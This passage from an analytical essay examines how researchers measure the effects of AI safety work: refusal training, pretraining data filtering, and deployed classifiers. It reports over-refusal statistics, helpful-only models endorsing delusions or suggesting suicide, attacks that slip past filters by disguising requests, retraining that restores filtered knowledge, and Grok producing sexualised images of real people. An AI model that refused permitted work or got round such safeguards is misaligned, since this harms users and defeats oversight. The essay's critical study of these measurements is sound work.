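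*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of five open models on several tests. The table gives the base model's score first and the assistant's second.

| Model | Success of harmful requests in several languages | Toxic text | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 19.8 → 0.8 | 48.2 → 4.4 | 2.1 → 4.6 |
| Apertus | 12.2 → 0.7 | 45.9 → 4.7 | 2.1 → 82.6 |
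| Apertus v1.5 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 7.9 → 7.8 | 3.6 → 83.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.7 → 2.1 | 45.9 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5 → 0.3 | 45.7 → 3.8 | 27.9 → 79.8 |

Toxic text fell by about 40 points in four of the models. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 19 points in Llama and by barely one in Qwen, whose base version had little room to improve. Neither measure changed much in Apertus v1.5 because its base version already scored low on both. Four of the five assistants also refused more than half of the harmless requests in a test designed to catch needless refusals (last column), a problem that did not appear in 2024.

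Developers also have figures from the training itself, but these are no substitute for comparing answers. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian model to refuse. The training measures were nearly perfect, but the model then refused none of 16 harmful requests that it had not seen in training.

### When a model neither refuses nor helps

The 2024 test counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Researchers still use such lists. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts every answer without a listed phrase as a successful attack, but it also reports a harmfulness score from 1 to 5.

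Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases works fairly well for assistants, which tend to refuse in stock wording, but badly for base models, which may repeat the request, ramble, or decline in words not on the list. All of these responses are counted as compliance, though none of them helps anyone do harm. The base models' 52 per cent "compliance" in 2024 was therefore probably too high, which would exaggerate how much harm training removed.

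Asking a judge about harm avoids this error, but it can make a model look safe because it fails to answer. In one of Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, averaged over many languages, the Apertus base model gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of harmful requests and the assistant to 10.5 per cent, so the measured rate more than tripled after training. But the judge also marked 44 per cent of the base model's scored replies to harmless requests as refusals, compared with 12.5 per cent for the assistant, which suggests that the base model often failed to answer whatever the request. The averages also include only replies that the judge could score, and some of the comparisons for the base model rest on fewer than 30 such replies.

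Judges also disagree about what counts as harm. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models re-mark a sample of answers to harmful requests, and each agreed with the main judge on fewer than three quarters of the answers. Agreement was 95 per cent on whether a model had refused a harmless request. Refusals are easier to recognise than harm, which helps explain why people still count them.

The right treatment of a useless answer depends on the question. Latif and colleagues tested a small reasoning model that often ran out of room before reaching a final answer. It answered 765 of 1,200 harmful requests, 140 of them unsafely. That is 18.3 per cent of its answers but only 11.7 per cent of the requests. They prefer the higher figure, since a missing answer is not a refusal. This is sensible for judging whether the model has learned restraint. For estimating harm, the lower figure is closer,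 because an answer that never arrives can't help anyone. (Even a complete harmful answer adds little if the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere.)

Even a perfectly accurate count of refusals could mislead, because a model that refuses nearly everything will look very safe on a list of harmful requests. *RefusalBench* gave 19 leading models the same 141 prompts about biological research, arranged in groups of three that differed only in how risky the work was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent, and the ranking by refusal rate did not match the ranking by how well models told risky prompts from harmless ones.

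### A base model that has already had some of the treatment

Since late 2022, the web has contained many chatbot conversations, including refusals. Some developers also filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data or add examples of safe behaviour. A base model trained on such material is a contaminated control, and comparing against it makes refusal training look less effective than it is. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, a base model with ordinary pretraining completed 44 per cent of unsafe prompts, while one with safety-focused pretraining completed 11 per cent, so later training could lower the second model's rate by at most 11 points.

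Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. To decide whether to add refusal training to a particular base model, the developer needs to know what the training adds to that model, even if the model is contaminated. Estimating how much harm all the safety work prevents requires a less contaminated control.

Contamination doesn't explain all of the refusals. LLaMA 1, one of the three models in the 2024 test, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT's release, and its base version still refused about half of the harmful requests. Many of its refusals, though, were statements that it didn't understand or didn't know how, which people often write on the internet. A phrase list counts these as refusals even if the harmfulness of the request had nothing to do with them.

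The wording around the request matters at least as much. A base model continues a document, so it tends to answer as whatever character the document implies. A further test, reported in the discussion under *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers, and all of them when the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant. If an assistant built on Pythia refused every harmful request, the measured effect of its training would be 87 percentage points with the first prompt and zero with the second.

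This applies to the Olmo 3 figures too, because Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and gave the later versions a chat format. Some of the 35-point drop on SORRY-Bench may therefore come from the format rather than the training. Running the base model with several formats and reporting the range would be an easy way to check.

Released assistants can also be poor evidence, because developers rarely disclose how they were trained. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), one official Mistral assistant complied with about 70 per cent of the harmful requests in a benchmark. Comparing it with its base model would provide little evidence about refusal training, since nobody outside the company knows how much the assistant received. The researchers therefore concentrated on base models that they trained themselves.

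### The helpful-only model and the previous release

Comparing the finished assistant with even a clean base model measures the effect of everything that happened after pretraining, not just refusal training. That includes learning to answer questions, which can increase harm because a model that answers clearly is more useful to everyone, including criminals.

In tests of Olmo 3, the measured improvement in safety varied about eightfold with the choice of control. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes variants that its developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. When Latif and colleagues tested the models on SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 per cent of the time, the variant trained on general tasks 55.7 per cent, and the variant trained to follow precise instructions 10.3 per cent. The finished assistant gave unsafe answers 3.9 per cent of the time,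 an improvement of 35, 52 or 6 percentage points, respectively. None of the three controls is a true helpful-only model, and their training differed in several ways, so these figures don't establish which comparison is right.

A helpful-only model is closer to what a company might release if it skipped refusal training, but making one usually involves other changes to training too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) explains how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related requests and refusals from the training examples, then rewarding the model for answering every query. The reward pushes the model towards compliance, so comparing this model with a refusal-trained one measures the difference between training a model to refuse and training it to comply.

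*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes base models trained to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems, with no examples of refusal. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some still often refused harmful requests. Refusal training would look less effective when compared with these models than with one rewarded for answering everything.

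Training a model to comply with everything also changes behaviour unrelated to refusal. The same study examined five existing helpful-only models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most endorsed users' delusions, and some gave dangerous or power-seeking answers to ordinary questions. Many also showed less sympathy, for instance by answering a recently bereaved user's question without mentioning the loss. One still refused many harmful requests, so it too would be a contaminated control.

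In a control experiment, models fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no flagrantly bad behaviour elsewhere, so the side effects come from the compliance examples and not from fine-tuning itself. The side effects vary considerably between models. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave bad answers in 7 per cent of cases, all in a few narrow areas, for example suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Extra training on a consistent character reduced many of the problems, though not the tendency to endorse delusions.

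The side effects of compliance training matter a lot for a broad measure of harm, but hardly at all for a narrow one, such as how often a model explains how to make a weapon. If compliance training makes the control model crueller to people in distress, refusal training will appear to prevent cruelty that compliance training introduced.

The previous release is the easiest control to obtain, and customers can use it to see whether the new product is safer than the old one. The comparison doesn't show why, because it is historical, like Utah's, but has no control area to adjust for other changes.

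### The same prompt, two models

Whatever the control, researchers can give both models identical prompts and compare the answers one by one. Olmo 3 comes in two finished versions, and one of them reasons at length before answering. On the same 436 SORRY-Bench requests, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6 per cent and the ordinary one to 3.9 per cent. The published rates and p value imply this breakdown:

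| | Ordinary version unsafe | Ordinary version safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version unsafe | 8 | 25 |
| Reasoning version safe | 9 | 394 |

Only the 34 requests on which the two versions differ help show which is safer. The test leaves out the other 402, much as a crossover design cancels out weather that affects both areas. If the versions were equally safe, each would be equally likely to do better on any of the 34 requests, and a split of 25 to 9 or a more uneven one would occur about 9 times in 1,000. Treating the answers as two unrelated samples would give a p value of about 0.02 instead of 0.009.

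Pairing controls for differences between prompts, but not between models. These two versions had different training data, so the test can't show that reasoning caused the extra unsafe answers. Showing that would require building two models that differ only in reasoning.

### OpenAI's controlled pair

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at OpenAI in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They wanted to replace ordinary refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the request whether to answer or refuse. That approach is brittle. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about igniting fireworks when it was worded like a technical problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the same question sound suspicious.

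Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative earns more. A model can therefore do well on a risky question by giving general information and withholding the operational details.

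The researchers trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers saw pairs of answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

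| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| Released models: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| Released models: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair of models, the share of answers rated unsafe fell from 13 to 10 per cent, and the share that reviewers put in the worst category fell by a third. An AI grader's scores showed safety gains mainly on "dual-use" prompts, where the user might have good or bad intentions. On openly malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe.

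The new training looks better in a comparison of the released models. GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3 on malicious prompts, a gain that did not appear in the controlled pair. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn safe completion better, which may be true, but the gain could equally come from any of the other changes between the two releases. Someone who compared only the released models would have credited all 10 points to the new training.

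The AI grader scored helpfulness only for safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal scored 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scored 2. The safe-completion model gained more than a point on malicious prompts, but much of that gain could come from adding safety advice to refusals. The human comparison is better evidence because reviewers chose the more helpful answer.

The grader also rated how harmful the unsafe answers were, on a four-step scale from negligible to high, and the safe-completion model's were milder. Severity matters because a model could halve its unsafe answers and still do more harm if the remaining ones were much worse. However, the main comparison includes only the unsafe answers, which come from different prompts for each model. The fairer comparison, which covers all answers, is in an appendix.

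The error bars reflect variation between answers, not how much the result would change if OpenAI trained the two models again. Since both models had safety training, the experiment shows which kind works better, but not how much harm either prevents. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed a third model trained the same way but without safety training.

### Whether the effect lasts

Developers often keep training a model after its safety training, and earlier studies of chatbots found that even harmless further training could weaken refusals. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Safety in this study mostly means avoiding careless actions. For example, if a user asks an agent to raise a patient's dose without saying by how much, a safe agent asks for the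 amount before changing anything.

Plaut trained four open models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, and on safety followed by helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (B − H) ÷ (S − H)

where S, H and B are the safety scores after safety training, after helpfulness training, and after both in that order. If H were 1.50, S 2.50 and B 2.34, persistence would be 0.84. That was in fact the average across the four models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.79 to 0.90 at one training setting and from 0.76 to 0.94 at the other.

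Plaut uses the model trained only on helpfulness as the control, rather than the starting model. Plaut argues that the starting model's score reflects its developers' earlier decisions and is little evidence of what happens when one kind of training follows another. The choice is sound because both models being compared have had helpfulness training, and they differ in whether safety training came first.

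Plaut also repeated the training with three random splits of the tasks, tested each model only on tasks it had not trained on, and scored it with a different AI judge from the one used in training. But the tasks all come from a single 144-task benchmark, and none of the four models was near the state of the art. The helpfulness training may also have been weak, which Plaut doubts but could not rule out. When safety training came second, it wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

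Olmo 3 allows a rough check on refusals in ordinary chat. Supervised fine-tuning cut unsafe answers on AILuminate by 30.6 points, and 25.6 of those points, or 84 per cent, remained in the finished assistant. This matches Plaut's figure only by coincidence, because the control here is the base model and the later stages may have included more safety examples. On SORRY-Bench, nearly the whole gain remained. Plain requests don't test how well refusals hold up against people trying to get around them.

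## Data filtering: training the same model twice

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside the model, where anyone who gets past the refusals can still reach it. Data filtering aims to keep that knowledge out. It also allows an unusually clean test, because researchers can train two models of identical design, one on the full set of documents and one on the filtered set.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Wyoming scientists could run the same storm with and without silver iodide only in a simulation, whereas the filtered and unfiltered models both exist, and anyone can download and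 question them.

The match between the filtered and unfiltered models isn't quite exact. The filtered models saw some of the remaining documents again to make up for the removed ones and reach 550 billion tokens. In one setting, the researchers also replaced removed documents with harmless scientific ones. The filtered models' scores therefore reflect the repeated or substituted text as well as the removal.

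### A keyword list and a classifier

The researchers were concerned about biological weapons, but they targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to such weapons and fairly harmless in itself. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in a collection that specialists had already picked out, and pruning left 6,178 terms. Only documents that contained at least two of these terms needed a further check, which ruled out 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents.

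The strict version of the filter removed every suspect document, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The lenient version passed the suspect documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish the proxy subjects from ordinary biology and other text. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more science, the strict version removed 9.36 per cent of documents and the lenient version 4.96 per cent. Building and running both steps added 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train the model.

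*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the keyword list caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a test, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. Missing target documents may be a worse error than flagging harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories slipped through, the models quickly became better at Spanish.

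### Guessing without the question

O'Brien and colleagues measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, but someone who knows no biology can score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer. Three other language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when they saw the answer options without the questions.

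This matters because the strictly filtered model scored 39.9 per cent on the full test. A model could score higher than that by always choosing the longest answer, so the gap between 39.9 and 25 per cent may not reflect knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also ran a version in which the model saw only the question, and calculated how probable it found each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare the options.

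| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the multiple-choice questions, filtering removed 35 to 50 per cent of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. When the researchers scored each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of the margin.

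The multiple-choice version probably still rewards some guessing. The published figures imply that the three models that saw only the answers averaged about 30 per cent on the 868 remaining questions, so the filtered models' scores of 34 to 37 per cent may reflect only a little real knowledge. But the separate scoring is so hard that even the unfiltered model scored only 36 per cent, so a model could know some of the subject and still score close to chance.

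The shortcut questions also tested some knowledge of biology, because a model that knows which of four statements is true can often answer without seeing the question. Strict filtering lowered the score on them from 73 to 49 per cent, a bigger drop than on the other questions.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because filtering removed examples of multiple-choice exams and made them worse at the format, not because they knew less biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on nearly 99,000 exam documents. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points.

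General ability held up well. The largest change was on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the unfiltered model scored 47.1 per cent and one of the filtered models 54.1. Removing virology from the training data is unlikely to have caused a seven-point gain on this test. Elsewhere in the paper the unfiltered model scores 51.9 on the same test, so most of the gain is probably noise.

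### One training run for each filter

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model for each combination of filters. Two models can differ by chance even if they train on the same documents, because they start from different random numbers and see the documents in a different order. Repeating the runs would show how large these differences are, but each run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the project's contract for pretraining came to $476,000.

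The four filtered models score within 3 points of each other on the multiple-choice test, and the unfiltered model scores 6 to 9 points above them. The limited number of questions alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of about 2 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the four filtered models probably come from only two main training runs, so they are not four independent repeats. The differences among them are too small to show which filter works best.

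The size of the effect is harder to generalise. The researchers wanted the models to have knowledge that filtering could remove, so they gave them more scientific text than usual in the final stage of training and trained them long enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50 per cent on the full test. An ordinary model of the same size might have known less, in which case filtering would have removed less.

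The filter was also closely matched to the test. Its keywords came from a collection that included the papers behind the test questions, and its classifier was trained on the same collection. A dangerous subject missing from those papers could pass through the filter without the test detecting it. This limitation is more serious than the single training runs, because repeating the runs would not fix it.

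### What the user can put back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. Filtering withstood substantial retraining on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards of this kind did. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

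This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add classifiers that screen requests and answers, but someone with a copy of the model can leave them out. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, argue that undoing the filtering in O'Brien's models would still take little computing power for someone with suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues largely agree, and expect the main obstacle to be getting good data.

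A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

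This greatly weakens any claim that filtering reduces harm as much as it reduces test scores. Suppose an unfiltered model can answer 43 of a user's 100 questions and a filtered one can answer 34. If both could answer 80 when given the right papers, and the user has those papers, the filter prevents nothing. Many current models can search the web themselves, so the user may not have to find the papers.

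O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little when the information is easy to find, since the user could search for it anyway. But in that case filtering had little harm to prevent. They also overlook that a model can explain a paper the user could find but not understand. Filtering should prevent the most harm when the knowledge is hard to find or scattered across many documents.

The experiment with abstracts doesn't show how much protection remains in such cases. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so answering them took little more than careful reading. Someone working on a real project would have to find many sources, judge which were right and carry out practical work. WMDP-Bio doesn't test those skills either, and only trials with human users can show how much a model helps with them.

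### Anthropic's version

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran at about the same time. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. Filtering reduced the score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on harmless subjects.

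Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because the margin above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. That is a fair way to express it, and it is close to the 35 to 50 per cent that O'Brien's models lost on multiple choice. But the fall was only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model knew very little to begin with. If some of the 8.7 points came from shortcuts, filtering removed more than a third of the real knowledge.

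With a published error of 0.4 points on each score, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If that is a standard error, the reduction could plausibly be from about 22 to 44 per cent. Chen and colleagues also chose the filter, and apparently how strict to make it, after comparing results, which may have made the reduction look somewhat larger than it is.

Their most useful finding may be about a filter that failed. They compared several ways of detecting harmful documents, and a large model following written instructions was the best at sorting artificial examples. But when they added it as a second filtering step, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. Without the unfiltered model for comparison, they would have had excellent accuracy figures for the filter and no sign that it didn't work.

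### Facts and habits

Removing a subject from a model's knowledge is different from making the model behave well. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain for harmful purposes, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for habits such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

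Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, provide some support for this. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. To this they added harmful material rewritten to explain why it was harmful, along with examples of refusals, and in some models they also tagged unsafe passages. They made these additions from the start of training, from 20 or 60 per cent of the way through, or not at all.

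With standard text generation, the base models that began getting the additions after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After further training on harmless mathematics, the model that began getting the additions at 20 per cent did best. With a special generation method that drops any continuation the model is likely to tag as unsafe, including the additions from the start of training worked best. Average scores on general tests differed by less than 2 points.

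Filtering alone did worse than filtering plus lessons about harm. But no model in the comparison trained on the raw, unfiltered text, so this doesn't show that filtering makes a model less safe than leaving the data alone. The effect of timing is also hard to isolate, since an earlier start means more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues reasonably answer that more material did not consistently make the models safer. However, their error bands come from sampling each model's answers five times, not from training it again, so the difference between starting at 20 per cent and at 60 per cent could easily be luck.

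Filtering can also change how well later refusal training works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, then taught its models to refuse medical questions. A model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A model trained with only the medical words and phrases blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and had no noticeable problem with ordinary requests. Developers therefore can't measure filtering and refusal training separately and add up the effects.

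### Larger models

The largest models in these public experiments with an unfiltered control have about 7 billion parameters. Frontier models are far more capable, so several teams have studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation if the filter blanked out medical words, and about one thirtieth if it removed whole documents. With both methods, the gap grew with model size, and the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

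Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters, on subjects that included virology and cybersecurity. They also trained each version three times, which O'Brien and colleagues lacked the resources to do, but only for tiny models trained on children's stories. In one example, a model that had seen no stories about deadlines predicted them as well as an unfiltered model that was 65 per cent of the way through training. A model evidently learns much of what it needs for a subject from other subjects, which limits what any filter can remove.

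Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, worked with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, up to 3 billion parameters. The effect of filtering again grew with model size, but modest further training on the removed data restored the lost performance at every size. They trained each model once and note that their scores measure skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

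Their results also show why a growing effect can be misleading. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' score for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins rose by 0.196 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), while the filtered models' score rose by 0.071, so the gap widened. A filter's effect, measured against the counterfactual baseline, can therefore grow even though each new filtered model is more capable in the dangerous subject than the last.

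Whether the trend continues in frontier models is unknown. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the agreement between his team's results and Anthropic's but found both hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that mention such filtering had said precisely how much they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that large companies can afford such experiments but keep their pretraining secret, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright.

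## Filters on live services: switching them on and counting before and after

A deployed filter screens requests and answers from outside the model, so its counterfactual baseline should be easy to get. O'Brien and colleagues had to train a second model to measure the effect of data filtering, but the operator of a deployed filter can switch it off. Anthropic has run tests of this kind. Most claims about safeguards in public use instead compare a service before and after a change, which makes them much harder to interpret.

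### One model, with and without the filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter made of two language models. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, generated examples of each, and trained the models to tell them apart. One model checks the request, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

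They then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and nobody found one method that worked on all ten test questions about weapons. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

The researchers replayed a random tenth of the attackers' requests with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Requests that got a detailed harmful answer |
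|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a filter on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and filters on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Adding both filters cut successful attacks from 14 to 0.5 per cent, a reduction of 96 per cent. But as the first row shows, 84 of every 100 attacks failed on a model with no safeguards. Crediting the safeguards with every failed attack would therefore give them 99.5 successes per 100, when they prevented only 15.5.

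Sharma and colleagues think so many attacks failed because people had distorted their questions to get past the filter. This makes 16 per cent the right baseline for those requests, but it probably understates what the same people would have got without a filter, because they would have asked plainly.

A second test used an improved filter for chemical weapons. The researchers first discarded any attack that failed on a helpful-only model. Of the remaining attacks, 86 per cent succeeded against a model with refusal training alone and fewer than 5 per cent once the filter was on. The drop was over 80 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the first test, mostly because of which attacks the researchers kept. The proportional reduction was about the same in both tests.

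On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, this filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

### Cheaper, but how much better?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. A first check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activity while it writes, and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier that examines the request and answer together. The table compares this design with three others.

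| Filter | Computing cost (earlier filter = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack requests | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large. The other gains depend more on which baseline is used. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell 87 per cent, from the 0.38 per cent published in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. The drop is just under a third when measured against the earlier filter in their own table, and refusals rose compared with the two intermediate designs.

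The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If the final version were as easy to break as the earlier filter, there would still be about a 15% chance that attackers found at most one weakness in that many requests. The filters also protected different Claude models, and the questions and bounties changed between rounds.

A filter can reduce harm even when it blocks nothing, because people who disguise a request to get past it tend to get a worse answer. Counts of blocked requests don't include this benefit. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 hard science questions using two kinds of disguise, its score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other.

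### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was giving 65 to 80 per cent fewer undesired replies in conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts a reply as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines. OpenAI estimated this reduction from live traffic, and also reported ratings by clinicians and scores from an automated test.

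| Subject | Undesired replies in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies that passed the automated test, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

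The headline figure compares the new model with a version of GPT-5 only seven weeks older. The clinicians OpenAI recruited compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their ratings can't be used to check the headline figure.

Their smaller percentages don't contradict it either. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of replies. If each clinician misjudged 15 per cent of replies at random, a pair would agree on about 75 per cent. A real fall from 40 bad replies in 100 to 10 would then look like a fall from 43 to 22, which is a 49 per cent reduction instead of 75 per cent.

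The automated scores have a worse problem, because OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). If two equally good models each fail independently on 10 per cent of conversations, a test made up only of the first model's failures will give the first model zero and the second about 90 per cent. Sponsors who start cloud seeding after a drought get a similar boost in their results. On two self-harm tests that existed before the August model's release, unacceptable replies fell by 44 and 47 per cent, still a substantial improvement.

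The live-traffic figures avoid that problem, but OpenAI changed more than the model. By late September it was already testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to a different model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the 65 per cent reduction to the new model and "additional safeguards" together.

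There is independent evidence that newer models behave better. Transluce, an AI evaluator, tested 77 versions of various companies' models in conversations with 157 simulated users. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the same models supplied directly to software developers. Apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the models rather than anything the companies added around them.

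None of OpenAI's figures measures what happened to users, such as whether they called a hotline, saw a doctor or hurt themselves. Better replies may well help, but how much they help depends on what people would have done otherwise. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* makes this argument about chatbots in general. Someone who would have called a friend has a different baseline from someone who would have talked to nobody.

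OpenAI's later announcements also report scores for replies. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in internal tests. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which count bad replies. If safe responses rose from 60 to 90 per cent of the total, for instance, they would increase by 50 per cent, while bad ones would fall by 75 per cent.

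### Grok before and after

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times estimated that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65 per cent, but it also counted sexualised images of men and children.

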